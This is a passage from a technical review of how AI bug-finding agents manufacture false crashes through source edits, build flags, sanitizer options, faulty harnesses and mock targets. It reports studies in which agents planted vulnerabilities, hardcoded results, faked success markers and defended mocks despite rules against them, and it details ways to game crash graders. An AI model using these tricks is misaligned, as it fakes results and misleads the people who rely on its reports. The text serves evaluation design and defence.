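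An added assertion needs similar care. An agent that suspects an overflow in parse_record might insert assert(n <= 16), which aborts the program if n is larger. If the agent inserts it just before line 5, it fires on a length byte of 17, even though the original program safely rejects that record at line 5. If the assertion goes just after line 5 instead, it never fires, which confirms that the check works.

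Delays are useful for studying race conditions. Suppose one thread checks that an object exists and uses it a microsecond later, while another thread frees the object at a random moment within a ten-millisecond period. The second thread frees the object between the check and the use in about one run in 10,000. A one-millisecond pause between the two steps raises this to about one in ten. Without the pause, a reviewer would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the crash.

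In an ordinary program, the operating system can suspend a thread between checking an object and using it, so if an agent's edit only adds a pause there, a resulting crash exposes an existing bug. If a lock protects both steps and a second thread needs that lock to free the object, pausing while holding the lock is harmless, because the second thread has to wait. But if the edit releases the lock during the pause, the second thread can free the object before the first thread uses it, and the edit has created the bug.

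Some cases depend on how long a thread could realistically stall. If the second thread always waits 30 seconds before freeing the object, adding a 31-second pause to the first thread may cause a crash that would otherwise require that thread to stall for about as long. The reviewer then has to decide whether an attacker could cause such a stall under the threat model.

### Reported cases

The clearest published account of a planted bug concerns web applications. In *RECEIPT*, Lyu, Shieh and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to look for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser. They observed the agent tampering with the application it was testing. In their example of a source edit, an agent adds a file containing the vulnerability it later "finds".

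In one experiment, the verifier checked only whether a script ran in the browser. The agent claimed 111 vulnerabilities, of which 10 were real. We can't attribute all the false claims to source edits, because Lyu and colleagues also saw agents run scripts directly in the verifier's browser and use privileges an attacker wouldn't have.

To fix this, the researchers re-run each submission on a clean copy, so any injected file stays behind in the agent's copy. With this and other restrictions, the system confirmed 30 vulnerabilities across 50 applications that had no flaws known to the researchers, and it had no false positives in the evaluation.

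Evidence from memory-safety work is thinner. Vo's account of source edits by Mozilla's agent includes no code. PentesterLab's *Reward hacking, shrinking harnesses, LLM-first SAST and agents that cheat* (2026) summarises the security company Securifera's article *The rise of offensive AI*. According to the summary, an agent asked to prove that a flaw is exploitable may quietly change the target's configuration, use information an attacker shouldn't have or alter the original assumptions. The newsletter's author also reports having seen agents cheat "a lot". This evidence is second-hand, and the summary mentions configuration changes but not source edits.

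No published report appears to describe a bug-finding agent inserting an abort call, or show the code of a memory error that an agent planted in a C or C++ target. Those edits to parse_record are therefore hypothetical, inferred from how the graders work.

Some teams try to rule out such findings in the agent's instructions. *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, includes a prompt telling OpenAI's Codex agent not to assume that an attacker controls the source code, environment variables or installed plugins, and to reject any finding that depends on such control. Codex wrote the prompt itself from a short request. Trail of Bits doesn't report any tampering with targets, but it found that Codex tended to skip parts of a codebase even when told to read all of it, and it built a tool to record which lines the agent had read. PentesterLab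 argues that a prompt isn't enough to enforce an attacker's starting conditions, and that someone must reproduce every successful exploit from the expected starting position.

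## Changes to compiler flags, sanitizer options and build settings

An agent can also cause a crash without editing the source, by changing how the compiler builds the program or the conditions in which it runs. Compiler flags determine which lines of the source end up in the program and which checks the compiler adds. Environment variables control what a sanitizer reports at run time, and the operating system or the fuzzer limits memory and time. According to *UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer*, LLVM's manual for the Clang sanitizer of that name, one of the sanitizer's checks may find more problems at higher optimisation levels, because it relies on what the optimiser can determine about an object's size.

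### An assertion that the release build omits

The compiler leaves out every C assertion when the build defines a macro named NDEBUG, as release builds commonly do. Suppose the supplied source of parse_record contained one more line:

```
  4      size_t n = data[0];
         assert(n != 0);
  5      if (n > 16) return -1;
```

Suppose also that the reference build defines NDEBUG. A file containing a single zero byte is an empty record. It passes both length checks, the copy moves no bytes and the function returns a checksum of 0. If an agent removes NDEBUG from the build settings and recompiles, the same file makes the program abort. Comparing the source with the reference copy shows no difference, because the assertion was there from the start, but restoring the build settings stops the crash.

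The abort shows that a developer wrongly assumed a record could never be empty, but the release program handles an empty record without a memory error. To report a bug in the release program, the agent would have to show that later code mishandles a checksum of 0.

A release build can also fail where a debug build works. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has a CHECK macro that stays in release builds and a DCHECK macro that works only in debug builds. Chromium's *CHECK(), DCHECK() and NOTREACHED()* warns that release builds omit any work done inside a DCHECK. If a crash appears only after an agent switches from a debug build to the release build, users can encounter it too.

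Agents can end up with a debug build by accident. According to Rust's *Profiles*, if nobody specifies a set of compiler settings, Rust's build tool, Cargo, picks one based on the command. The command `cargo build` selects the development settings, which turn on debug assertions and overflow checks, according to RustWiki. This is one way to get the debug-build false positives that Baxevanis describes.

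### What each setting can add

The table lists the main settings an agent could change. "Shipped program" means the build that users run.

| Change | Crash it can add | Defect in the shipped program? |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on debug assertions | Abort when an assumption fails | Only if the program misbehaves without the assertion |
| Check for unsigned wraparound | Report on arithmetic that C permits | Only if the wrapped value does harm later |
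| Turn on fuzzing-only code | Crash behind a check that the build skips | Yes, if a real input can pass that check |
| Make sanitizer options stricter | Report on behaviour the project tolerates | Depends on the option |
| Apply a sanitizer to only part of the program | False report about memory that other code wrote | No |
| Lower a memory or time limit | Stop during ordinary use | No, if the limit is the only cause |
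| Shrink the stack | Stack overflow in nested calls | Only if the stack can also run out for users |
| Turn on AddressSanitizer | Stop at an invalid memory access | Almost always |

### Checks for permitted behaviour

When an unsigned number in C exceeds its maximum, it wraps around to zero. GNU's *Basics of Integer Overflow* explains that the C standard guarantees this for the usual unsigned types, but that signed overflow is undefined and may have any effect, including a buffer overrun. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer can check for both. The flag -fsanitize=undefined turns on its standard group of checks, which includes signed overflow but not unsigned wraparound.

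The checksum in parse_record can't wrap, because 16 bytes add up to at most 4,080. If it were a 32-bit hash that multiplied the running total by 31 before adding each byte, any seven lower-case letters would make it wrap, which is normal for a hash. With the unsigned-overflow check on, the sanitizer would report an overflow for a valid record.

By default the program prints that report and keeps running. An oracle that accepts any sanitizer report would count this as a crash, but one that checks only whether the program stopped would not. To pass the second check, the agent could add -fno-sanitize-recover, which makes the program exit after a report. When flags for the same check conflict, Clang applies the last one, so an agent could leave the supplied flags in place and append its own.

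The standard group of checks can also report arithmetic that a project has deliberately made safe. Some projects compile with -fwrapv, which makes signed integers wrap around on overflow, but according to LLVM, the signed-overflow check stays active even then.

### Fuzzing-only code

A fuzzer's random changes to a file usually invalidate its checksums, so a program that verifies them rejects most of the inputs immediately. The manual for libFuzzer, LLVM's widely used fuzzer, proposes a common macro, FUZZING_BUILD_MODE_UNSAFE_FOR_PRODUCTION, that projects can use to disable code that hinders fuzzing. Its examples are skipping the checksum on each part of a PNG image and seeding random numbers with a fixed value instead of the clock.

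If an agent defines this macro, an image with a wrong checksum may reach code that it couldn't reach in the release build. The crash can still be real, because anyone can calculate a PNG checksum. To find out, the agent should correct the checksum and run the image on the release build. If the skipped check verified a digital signature instead, an attacker would need the signing key to correct the file. A fixed seed raises a similar problem, because an input may cause a crash only with a sequence of random numbers that the release program rarely or never produces.

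AddressSanitizer can also change which code runs. Source files can contain sections that the compiler includes only when it is on, and a mistake in one of those sections does not affect users.

Agents also use unusual builds legitimately. In Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day*, an OpenAI model built the compression library zlib with AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer. It also compiled variants with options such as INFLATE_STRICT and PKZIP_BUG_WORKAROUND to reach code that the default build leaves out. Trail of Bits reports several findings but doesn't say which, if any, came from those variants. A crash that occurs only with one of these options affects only people who build zlib with it.

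### Sanitizer options at run time

AddressSanitizer reads the environment variable ASAN_OPTIONS when the program starts, so an agent can change its behaviour without recompiling. LLVM's *asan_flags.inc* lists the options and their defaults. One option, strict_init_order, is off by default. When it is on, the sanitizer treats any use of another module's global variables during global variable setup as an error, even if those variables are already initialised.

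Projects also choose their own defaults. In a 2024 copy of Firefox's source, Mozilla turns off the check for memory allocated with one family of functions and released with another, such as `new` followed by `free`. C++ doesn't allow this, but it may be harmless when both families share an allocator. An agent that turns the check back on could therefore collect reports that Mozilla chose not to receive.

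Mozilla also sets AddressSanitizer to return a null pointer for oversized memory requests, so the program can handle the failure. With the opposite setting, AddressSanitizer ends the program at the request, even if the next line would have handled a null pointer correctly.

These options change which events count as errors, whereas an incomplete build can make the sanitizer report an error that never happened. MemorySanitizer tracks which bytes the program has set, but only in code that the compiler has instrumented with the sanitizer's checks. LLVM warns that leaving out any code, even a library, may produce false reports. Suppose the test harness for parse_record unpacks its input with a decompression library that the agent compiled without the sanitizer. The library sets every byte correctly, but MemorySanitizer doesn't record this. When line 5 tests the length byte, the sanitizer wrongly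 reports that the program used a value it never set.

### Memory, time and stack limits

By default, libFuzzer treats an input as a failure if the process uses more than 2,048 megabytes of memory or the input takes more than 1,200 seconds to run. An agent can lower either limit until normal work exceeds it. libFuzzer checks total memory use only once a second, so a short run might finish before the check, but a separate limit on the size of a single allocation applies without that delay. Even without tampering, a limit can be too low. According to Chromium, some of its fuzzing targets, such as the page-rendering engine Blink, need more than the default memory limit just to start.

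The sanitizers' shared options, as copied in FreeBSD's source code, include a hard memory limit, which aborts the process, and a soft one, which makes further allocations fail. If the soft limit leads the program to use a null pointer, the original source lacks a needed check. Whether that matters depends on whether an attacker could make memory run out in normal use.

Enabling a sanitizer can make a program overflow its stack even if the agent hasn't changed the stack limit. According to LLVM's documentation, AddressSanitizer can make a program use up to three times as much stack. Suppose a parser allows 10,000 levels of nesting and each level takes 300 bytes. The release build needs about 3 megabytes, well within the 8-megabyte limit common on Linux. With three times the usage, it needs about 9 megabytes and crashes.

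### Why changing a flag isn't always cheating

Rejecting every crash that needs a changed flag would also reject many genuine bugs. For example, without line 6, parse_record reads past the end of the input when given the earlier file. An ordinary release build would probably just return a wrong checksum, while AddressSanitizer stops the program at the invalid read.

If the reference build has no sanitizer, C(S₀, B₀, H₀, x) is 0 for this file, just as it is for the empty record and the assertion. But the release program makes the invalid read with or without the sanitizer, and it never performs the assertion's abort. An attacker can exploit an invalid read without choosing any compiler flags, so the bug satisfies the threat-model rule.

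Requiring a crash in the shipped build would be a poor way to rule out manufactured crashes. LLVM advises against linking AddressSanitizer into production programs, so shipped builds almost never include it. Mozilla gives a high severity rating to Firefox bugs such as use-after-free errors when AddressSanitizer reports them, generally without building an exploit, because it assumes an attacker could exploit any of them with enough effort.

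A reviewer can add only the sanitizer to the reference settings to separate its effect from that of other changes. If an agent turned on AddressSanitizer and also removed NDEBUG, the reviewer's build would keep NDEBUG, so the assertion in parse_record would not fire, but AddressSanitizer would still report the invalid read. The reviewer also has to watch for the sanitizer's side effects, such as extra stack use.

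### Choosing a reference build

Benchmark designers can avoid much of this argument by specifying the build in which a crash counts. Chromium's security guidance for agents describes Release, Debug and ASAN builds. The ASAN build turns on AddressSanitizer but leaves debug mode off, so it can expose memory errors without running the DCHECKs. That makes it the natural choice for a benchmark about memory errors in the shipped browser. A benchmark that credits failed debug checks, as *SEC-bench Pro* does for JavaScript engines, can specify a debug build instead.

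The reference build can differ from what users run, but its designers should know how. hebasto (2024), in *build*, an issue about Bitcoin Core, pointed out that OSS-Fuzz compiled the project's dependencies in debug mode, which adds checks to the C++ standard library. Setting one more preprocessor option by hand removed those checks. "Debug build" is therefore too vague, and the task should specify the compiler version, the full list of flags, the environment variables and the limits.

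Prompts are usually less exact. Trail of Bits gave Codex a goal that accepted only bugs reachable in the "normal/default client configuration" of a Kubernetes library. This wording excludes unusual client settings but doesn't specify a compiler or a memory limit. Trail of Bits also asks Codex to look for shortcuts in its own goals and close them before a run starts.

A fixed build hides real bugs that appear only in other builds. Suppose a parser reads a 32-bit length and rejects the input if length + 4 is greater than the file size. On a 32-bit system, a length of 4,294,967,294 makes the sum wrap around to 2, and the input passes. On a 64-bit system, the sum doesn't wrap and the check works. If the reference build is 64-bit, an agent that reports the overflow gets no credit, even though owners of 32-bit devices are at risk.

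Chromium makes a similar trade-off when handling bugs. It treats a bug as a security issue only if it affects a version and configuration of Chrome that the project ships. It may classify a problem that appears only with other compiler flags as an ordinary bug or as one with no security impact, and the fix may not reach a release branch. That is reasonable for a company protecting Chrome's users, but a library that other people compile in many ways needs a policy that covers more configurations.

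A benchmark can name several reference builds, such as 32-bit and 64-bit versions with AddressSanitizer, and report which of them crashed, though each build takes time to compile and run. The agent can still use any settings while searching, as long as the grader runs the final input only on the named builds. A crash that occurs only in other builds could go to a human reviewer without earning an automatic reward.

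### Reported cases

There seems to be no public case of a bug-finding agent changing compiler flags or sanitizer options to obtain a crash. The closest case is at Mozilla, where agents turned on a run-time Firefox preference meant for testing. Help Net Security quotes Grinstead as saying that Mozilla tells an agent to keep working until it triggers AddressSanitizer, and updates the scaffold whenever a changed precondition causes a false positive. The instruction to keep working could push an agent to change settings, but the interview mentions no change to a compiler flag.

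PentesterLab mentions, second-hand, agents that quietly change a target's configuration, but it is discussing exploits and doesn't name a setting. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists editing test configuration and timeouts as ways ordinary coding agents can pass a test without solving the task.

The lack of cases is weak evidence that agents don't do this. Graders such as CyberGym's use their own builds, so changing flags there wouldn't improve an agent's score. Where a grader uses the agent's settings, a change can be hard to notice afterwards. For example, an agent can set ASAN_OPTIONS for a single command without writing it to any file, and only a log of the commands or of the program's environment would record it.

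## Test harnesses and proofs of concept that contain their own bug

An agent can also introduce a bug in the code that calls the target, without changing the target or its build settings. A test harness passes a C function a pointer to the input and the input's length, and the function usually can't check either. If the harness passes too large a length, the target makes an invalid memory access, and the sanitizer report locates the error in the target's code.

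### A harness that overstates its input

This harness for parse_record reserves 8 bytes for the input but declares a size of 32:

```
1  int main(int argc, char **argv) {
2      FILE *f = fopen(argv[1], "rb");
3      if (!f) return 1;
4      uint8_t *data = malloc(8);     /* room for 8 bytes */
5      fread(data, 1, 8, f);
6      parse_record(data, 32);        /* declares 32 bytes */
7      free(data);
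8  }
```

Take an eight-byte file with a length byte of 16. Line 5 of parse_record accepts the length because 16 bytes fit in buf. Line 6 accepts it because 16 is less than the declared size minus one, which is 31. The copy on line 7 then reads 16 bytes, but only seven of them lie inside the block. AddressSanitizer stops the program and prints a report like this, again shortened:

```
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: heap-buffer-overflow
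READ of size 16
    #0 __asan_memcpy
    #1 parse_record   record.c:7
    #2 main           harness.c:6
0 bytes after 8-byte region, allocated by:
    #0 malloc
    #1 main           harness.c:4
```

Any length byte from 8 to 16 has this effect, so about one random file in 28 crashes the program. A correct harness would pass the true size of 8, and line 6 would reject the record.

The report is accurate about where the invalid read happened, but the same file would cause the same type of error on the same line, past the end of a block of the same size, if the harness were correct and line 6 of parse_record were missing. Xiaomi's rule of matching the error type and function to a known bug would accept both crashes if the grader ran the agent's harness. The cases differ only in the value of size at the call, which a reviewer can find in the harness source or with a debugger.

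A crash inside the harness doesn't prove that the harness is at fault either. Suppose a library function returns a pointer to memory that the library has already released. A harness that follows the documentation and reads that memory will crash in its own code, although the bug is in the library.

If the task supplied a harness, restoring the original exposes the agent's edit. But many tasks ask the agent to write the harness, so there is no original to restore, and the reviewer has to judge whether the agent's harness is sound.

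### Rules for a sound harness

FuzzingBrain, a project that uses language models to audit and write harnesses, has published four principles for this purpose.

| Principle | What the harness must do | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Logic correctness | Contain no bugs of its own | Reserving 8 bytes and declaring 32 |
| API protocol compliance | Follow the library's rules on call order, arguments and cleanup | Using a decoder before calling its setup function |
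| Security boundary respect | Use public functions, or show that public functions can reach the same crash | Calling libpng's internal header reader in a state that no PNG file can produce |
| Entry point adequacy | Test code that attackers can reach and that handles memory | Sending all the input to a logging function |

FuzzingBrain divides the first two principles into 16 checks. One of them forbids the harness from keeping data between runs. A fuzzer typically calls the same harness repeatedly in one process, so data left over from one input can cause a crash on a later, harmless input. The third principle requires more judgement. A language model that doesn't know the project tends to reject any function that looks internal, so FuzzingBrain has a senior reviewer decide borderline cases.

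To test the principles, the study audited 586 harnesses from 70 C and C++ projects on OSS-Fuzz. Maintainers or experienced contributors had written most of them. A model applied the 16 checks and had to cite a line of code for each claim. To confirm each suspected fault, the system then built inputs aimed at it and ran the harness for 60 seconds. The audit found 53 violations, and maintainers confirmed or merged the fixes for 45 of them.

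Fourteen of the 53, or 2.4% of all the harnesses, could produce false reports from AddressSanitizer or LeakSanitizer, which detects memory that a program never releases. Some of the 14 cause only false leak reports, which an oracle like Zhang and colleagues' ignores. The true rate of faulty harnesses could be higher, because a harness can pass all 16 checks and still be wrong.

Harness mistakes can also hide real bugs. A harness for the YAML library libyaml treated a return value of 1 as failure when it meant success, so the harness stopped after the first successful step. Adding one exclamation mark raised the number of code branches covered from 166 to 2,479. In a harness for OpenSSL, calls in the wrong order kept the encryption code from running. After FuzzingBrain corrected the order, the fuzzer took seconds to find an out-of-bounds read that had been in the code for more than 25 years.

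The OpenSSL crash depends on a harness edit, so it fits the definition of a candidate manufactured crash. But any program can call OpenSSL's functions in the correct order, so the edit gives the attacker no new capabilities and the bug is real. A grader that accepts only crashes from the supplied harness would reject it.

### False crashes without cheating

Harnesses written by language models cause false crashes far more often. In *FalseCrashReducer*, Amusuo, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied OSS-Fuzz-Gen, a Google system in which several agents write, run and revise harnesses. The system focuses on functions that existing harnesses barely reach. These functions are often deep inside a program and receive data that earlier code has already checked.

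One example is crxDecodePlane, a function in the photo library LibRaw. It takes a pointer to a complete image structure, which other LibRaw functions normally prepare first, and reads the fields without checking them. The paper shows a harness that passes it a buffer of up to 2,048 random bytes. If the buffer is too small to hold the structure, the function reads past the end of the buffer.

The researchers added two agents to reduce such crashes. One, a function analyzer, reads the target function and the code that calls it before OSS-Fuzz-Gen writes a harness. It lists the conditions the harness must meet, such as which setup functions to call and how a pointer relates to its stated size. For `parse_record`, the list should say that `data` must point to at least `size` bytes.

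The other new agent, the crash validator, examines crashes that OSS-Fuzz-Gen has already attributed to the target. It works backwards from the crash through the calling code and decides whether any path from the program's normal entry points could create the same conditions.

The evaluation used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and made ten attempts at each of 1,555 functions from 336 projects. Without the function analyzer, OSS-Fuzz-Gen produced 5,080 crashes and classified 3,583 of them (71%) as false. With the analyzer, the total number of crashes fell by only 5%, to 4,835. A model judged that 39% of harnesses met every listed condition without the analyzer and 63% did with it.

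Amusuo and colleagues examined 20 of the remaining crashes to find out why the list of conditions hadn't prevented them. Twelve occurred in functions other than the one the analyzer had studied, and four occurred deeper in the code that the target function calls. In one case, another agent had suggested a change to cover more code, and the change broke a listed condition.

The crash validator had a larger effect. It rejected 1,696 of the 2,785 crashes (61%) that the earlier stage had attributed to the target. But when the researchers reviewed 20 of its analyses by hand, they found only ten reliable. They also ran it three times on each of 200 crashes, and all three verdicts agreed for only 68%.

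The 71% figure is a rough estimate because it comes from the system's own classification and the researchers didn't check each crash. Even so, honest mistakes in generated harnesses are clearly common. Amusuo and colleagues attribute the false crashes to the difficulty of preparing valid inputs and program state and report no deliberate tampering, so a high rate of faulty harnesses is not evidence of reward hacking.

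### Proofs of concept that imitate the target

Some agents attack a mock target instead of the real one, meaning code that imitates the vulnerable software. Suppose a task accepts a short C program as a proof of concept. The agent could paste a copy of parse_record without line 5 into that program and call the copy with an overlong record. AddressSanitizer would report a stack-buffer-overflow in parse_record, even though the supplied function never ran.

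As with the OpenSSL script that Chen re-ran, a clean re-run doesn't expose this trick, because the faulty code is part of the submission. A clean re-run would expose a mock that replaced the target in the agent's workspace. A grader that accepts only input bytes and runs its own copy of the target on them rules out both.

In *POC-GYM*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents submit programs that only appear to exploit the target. They gave coding agents the source code of Java projects with 20 known vulnerabilities and asked them to write a Java program that exploited each one. A program passed the run-time check if it exited normally and printed a fixed success marker. In some runs, the agent also received a trace (a suspected route from an attacker's input to a dangerous operation), and its program had to reach the end of that route.

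Of 338 runs, 116 passed the run-time check. The researchers then recorded which lines each passing program executed to see whether it reached the method known to contain the vulnerability. Only 65 did, so 44% of the apparent successes were false. Traces helped somewhat. In runs with a trace, 21 of 64 passing programs missed the vulnerable method, compared with 30 of 52 in runs without one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the runs with traces also had to pass a stricter check. Reaching the vulnerable method doesn't prove that a program exploited it, so there may be fewer than 65 genuine exploits.

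Gezgin and colleagues read the programs that had missed the vulnerable method and sorted the errors into categories:

- **Hardcoded:** The program contains the expected result instead of obtaining it from the target. For a code-injection flaw in Apache Dubbo, a framework for Java services, an agent wrote its own script engine called "FakeJS" that returned fixed values. The program met the output requirement without using Dubbo's own scripting or routing code.
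- **Simulation:** The program contains its own version of the vulnerable code. The archive library plexus-archiver had a flaw that let a file name containing "../" write outside the chosen folder. An agent wrote its own unpacking method with the same flaw and attacked that. A comment in the code says that the method simulates the library's vulnerable logic.
- **Bad validation:** The program reports success without good evidence. Another program for the Dubbo flaw did call Dubbo's routing code and then looked for a file that a successful attack would create. If the file was missing, the program printed the success marker anyway. A comment argued that reaching the vulnerable code was enough.

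Another category, "not malicious", resembles harness misuse. The library plexus-utils runs system commands for other programs, and a flaw in how it handled quotation marks let attackers inject commands. The agent was supposed to use this flaw to create a certain file, but its program used the library as intended, passing it the command that creates the file.

Much of this broke the agents' instructions, which prohibited reimplementing complex library classes and printing the success marker without checking for a real effect. The instructions allowed a small stand-in for a missing helper class. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, all from 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

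### When the real software is hard to build

Mock targets also appear when agents have to build the vulnerable software themselves. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, into exercises for coding agents. Its agents start with a short description and some links, and have to obtain the software, write tests that detect the flaw and produce a fix. The vulnerability test must fail before the fix and pass after it.

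The paper's version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 reports that the system attempted 554 vulnerabilities and claimed success on 499. The researchers checked all 499 by hand and rejected 187. The largest group of rejections, 94 cases, used mock implementations instead of the real software. In 42 of those, the real software was unavailable, for example because the repository had been deleted or the product was behind a paywall.

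The other 145 rejected cases break down as follows.

| Problem | Cases |
|---|---|
| Mock implementation, although the software was available | 52 |
| Test that searches the source text instead of attacking the program | 51 |
| Environment that gives away the fix | 24 |
| Invalid fix | 8 |
| Test that bypasses the user interface | 5 |
| Invalid test | 5 |

That leaves 312 valid exercises, or 56% of the vulnerabilities attempted. The paper's headline rate of 66.2% excludes cases the researchers consider impossible to reproduce.

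The 42 cases with unavailable software aren't fully excusable, because the first agent in the process could have returned an error if the software was proprietary or its source was missing. The system would then have abandoned the impossible case instead of counting a mock as a success.

In the other 52 cases, Luo and colleagues traced most of the problems to early decisions that later agents accepted. In one case, the first agent chose a mock because it considered the source program "too complex". The final agent was supposed to find and remove mocks, but it sometimes defended them, arguing in one instance that building the whole project would be very complex. All the agents were told to avoid mocks. Luo and colleagues conclude that agents put finishing the task ahead of the rules when a faithful reproduction becomes difficult.

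### Crashes and other signals of success

Much of the evidence on mock targets comes from tasks where success doesn't mean causing a crash. In PoC-Gym, a program has to exit normally to pass the run-time check, so a program that crashes fails. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) presents CVE-Genie, and *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents VulnSage. The table below also includes these two systems, and their countermeasures are discussed next.

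| Source | Sign of success or of a bug | Does it involve crashes? |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain | Sanitizer report | Yes, and memory leaks |
| Amusuo and colleagues | Crash while fuzzing | Yes |
| Gezgin and colleagues | Normal exit and a printed marker | No |
| Luo and colleagues | Results of test scripts | For some vulnerabilities |
| Ullah and colleagues | A script confirms the exploit and prints a secret string | For some vulnerabilities |
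| Chen and colleagues | An effect such as running a chosen command or reading a chosen file | No |

The rates from PoC-Gym may not apply to crash tasks, because faking a sanitizer report in a named function takes a little more work than printing a marker, which takes one line of code. In CVE-Factory, more than 75% of the memory-safety cases passed the manual check, well above the overall rate. But an agent can still fake the expected output whenever it supplies a program rather than an input file.

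### Critics and anti-cheat checks

CVE-Genie, which also reproduces known vulnerabilities, pairs the agents that do the work with critic agents that review it. The Setup Critic checks the installation log for a mock project or for vulnerabilities the agent added to make the exploit easier. The Exploit Critic checks whether the exploit relies on improper changes to the environment or on artificial assumptions. The Verifier Critic examines the script that decides whether the exploit worked.

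Ullah and colleagues mention added vulnerabilities, which is relevant to planted bugs, but they give no example or count. Their list of recurring setup mistakes includes mock projects, wrong software versions and servers the agent never checked, but not planted bugs.

In one example from the paper, feedback from the Verifier Critic made a verifier script harder to pass with a fake exploit. A flaw in the Python library sqlparse let deeply nested input exceed the limit on nested function calls, which raises a RecursionError. The first script accepted an exploit if the process failed and its output contained the word "RecursionError", so an exploit could pass by printing that word and exiting with an error. After the critic's feedback, the script checked the installed version, caught the actual exception and required its stack trace to include the library's file sqlparse/sql.py. An exploit could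 still pass by raising the exception from its own code under the same file name.

Ullah and colleagues tested how much this review helps, using 15 vulnerabilities that the full system had reproduced consistently. Without the Verifier Critic, the system correctly reproduced eight of them. However, the critics reject valid work at a higher rate than they accept invalid work.

The setup agent usually corrected small problems after one round of feedback, but mock projects remained even after five. The researchers therefore allow only one round at this stage. A critic can stop a mock project from counting as a success even if its feedback can't get the agent to build the real software.

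Results from CVE-Factory suggest that a critic shouldn't rely on the other agents' explanations. With an early version of its prompt, CVE-Factory's separate judge made 16 false-positive judgements in 70 cases, mainly because it accepted excuses written by earlier agents. Luo and colleagues then gave the judge ten categories of problems to look for and told it to ignore those excuses. The revised judge agreed with human reviewers on all 500 cases in a follow-up test. CVE-Factory also hides the tests and the fix from the agent that builds the environment, so that this agent can't just produce the expected results.

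VulnSage, which looks for flaws in Java and JavaScript libraries, uses checks that depend less on a model's judgement. If an exploit is meant to make a library run an injected command, a static check rejects it before it runs if it calls Java's or JavaScript's command functions directly. For code injection, a dynamic check requires the library's own function to be on the call stack when the injected code runs, so an exploit can't pass by running the code itself.

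These checks would stop many simple fakes, but they have gaps. The "not malicious" program for plexus-utils would probably pass both, because it never calls Java's command function itself and the library is on the call stack when the command runs. An exploit could also hide a forbidden call by building the function's name from pieces of text. Chen and colleagues tested VulnSage with other parts removed, but not without the anti-cheat checks, so the effect of these checks is unknown.

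PoC-Gym's comparison with the known vulnerable method is stricter, but it works only if the grader already knows where the bug is. For a new bug, a grader can still require that the crash happen in the supplied library rather than in a copy, by compiling the library itself and checking which file the crashing code came from. The harness that declares 32 bytes would pass this check too, because the real parse_record does make the invalid read.

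### Libraries that crash when callers break the rules

Suppose the documentation for parse_record requires data to point to at least size readable bytes. The harness that reserves 8 bytes and declares 32 breaks this rule. C gives the function no general way to find out how much memory lies behind a pointer, so parse_record can't check the declared size. The crash therefore shows a bug in the harness, not in parse_record.

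The answer is less obvious if the library could have checked the rule. FlexBuffers, a format for storing structured data, has a function called GetRoot that reads the last two bytes of a buffer without checking that the buffer has two bytes. GetRoot crashed when a generated harness passed it a single byte. The crash validator studied by Amusuo and colleagues rejected this crash because flatc, a program that reads FlexBuffers files, first calls a verification function that requires at least three bytes.

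That reasoning is sound for flatc, but other programs can call GetRoot too. If one of them reads files from strangers and skips the verification, an attacker can crash it with a one-byte file. If the documentation requires callers to verify untrusted data first, the vulnerability is in that program. An agent that reports it should name the program and supply a file that crashes it. The FlexBuffers maintainers might still add a length check to GetRoot as a precaution, but the original crash wouldn't count as a vulnerability in the library.

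Whether a crash counts can depend on whose calls the reviewer considers. In one of the cases where the crash validator gave inconsistent verdicts, it classified a crash as feasible in one analysis because three public functions could trigger it, and as infeasible in another because the project itself used those functions correctly. For a library, the first approach is usually better because most calls come from other people's programs, but it should count only crashes that a caller can trigger while following the documentation.

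FuzzingBrain's principles lead to the same conclusion. A harness that uses only public functions satisfies the principle about security boundaries, but it must also follow the library's rules. Reproducing a crash through public functions is therefore necessary but not sufficient.

A crash can be a real bug even when the caller broke a documented rule. If parse_record exists to read untrusted files, a missing length check is still a bug even if the documentation states that "records must be well formed". The attacker controls the record's contents, and a caller could check that the record is well formed only by parsing it, which is parse_record's job. FlexBuffers is different because the library supplies a verification function that callers can use.

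The hardest cases are when the documentation doesn't mention the rule. The function analyzer then infers the rule from existing callers, which can hide real bugs. Suppose parse_record lacks line 5, but every current caller happens to reject records longer than 16 bytes. An agent might infer that callers must do this and dismiss the overflow. Someone writing a new caller would have no way of knowing about the rule. Amusuo and colleagues acknowledge that overly strict conditions can make their system miss real bugs.

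A grader can settle many of these disputes by asking for a second harness that uses only public functions and follows every documented rule. If the crash still occurs, the agent has good evidence of a bug in the supplied library. The parse_record harness no longer causes a crash once it declares the true size of 8, because line 6 rejects the record.

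## Why an agent would manufacture a crash

Training can teach an agent to manufacture crashes even if its developers never intended this. The argument has five premises:

1. The agent can edit something that affects the score, such as the target, the build settings or the test harness.
2. The grader runs the edited version.
3. At least a few attempts make such an edit.
4. Tampering earns the reward more often than honest search does.
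5. Nothing penalises the tampering.

If all five premises hold, tampering is more common among rewarded attempts than among all attempts, and training makes it more common. In many real setups, at least one premise fails. No published experiment appears to test the whole argument by rewarding agents for crashes, so most of the evidence comes from programming tasks and security evaluations.

### How rare tampering can dominate the rewards

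Suppose 1% of attempts tamper and always succeed, while honest attempts succeed 0.5% of the time. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 earn a reward by tampering. The other 9,900 produce about 50 honest successes, so about two thirds of the rewarded attempts are tampered. In general, the tampered share of rewards is

qt / (qt + (1 − q)h)

where q is the share of attempts that tamper, t is how often tampering succeeds and h is how often honest search succeeds. The result depends heavily on these three numbers.

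| Attempts that tamper | Tampering succeeds | Honest search succeeds | Tampered share of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 0.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.5% | 17% |
| 10% | 100% | 0.5% | 96% |
| 1% | 100% | 83% | 1% |
| 1% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

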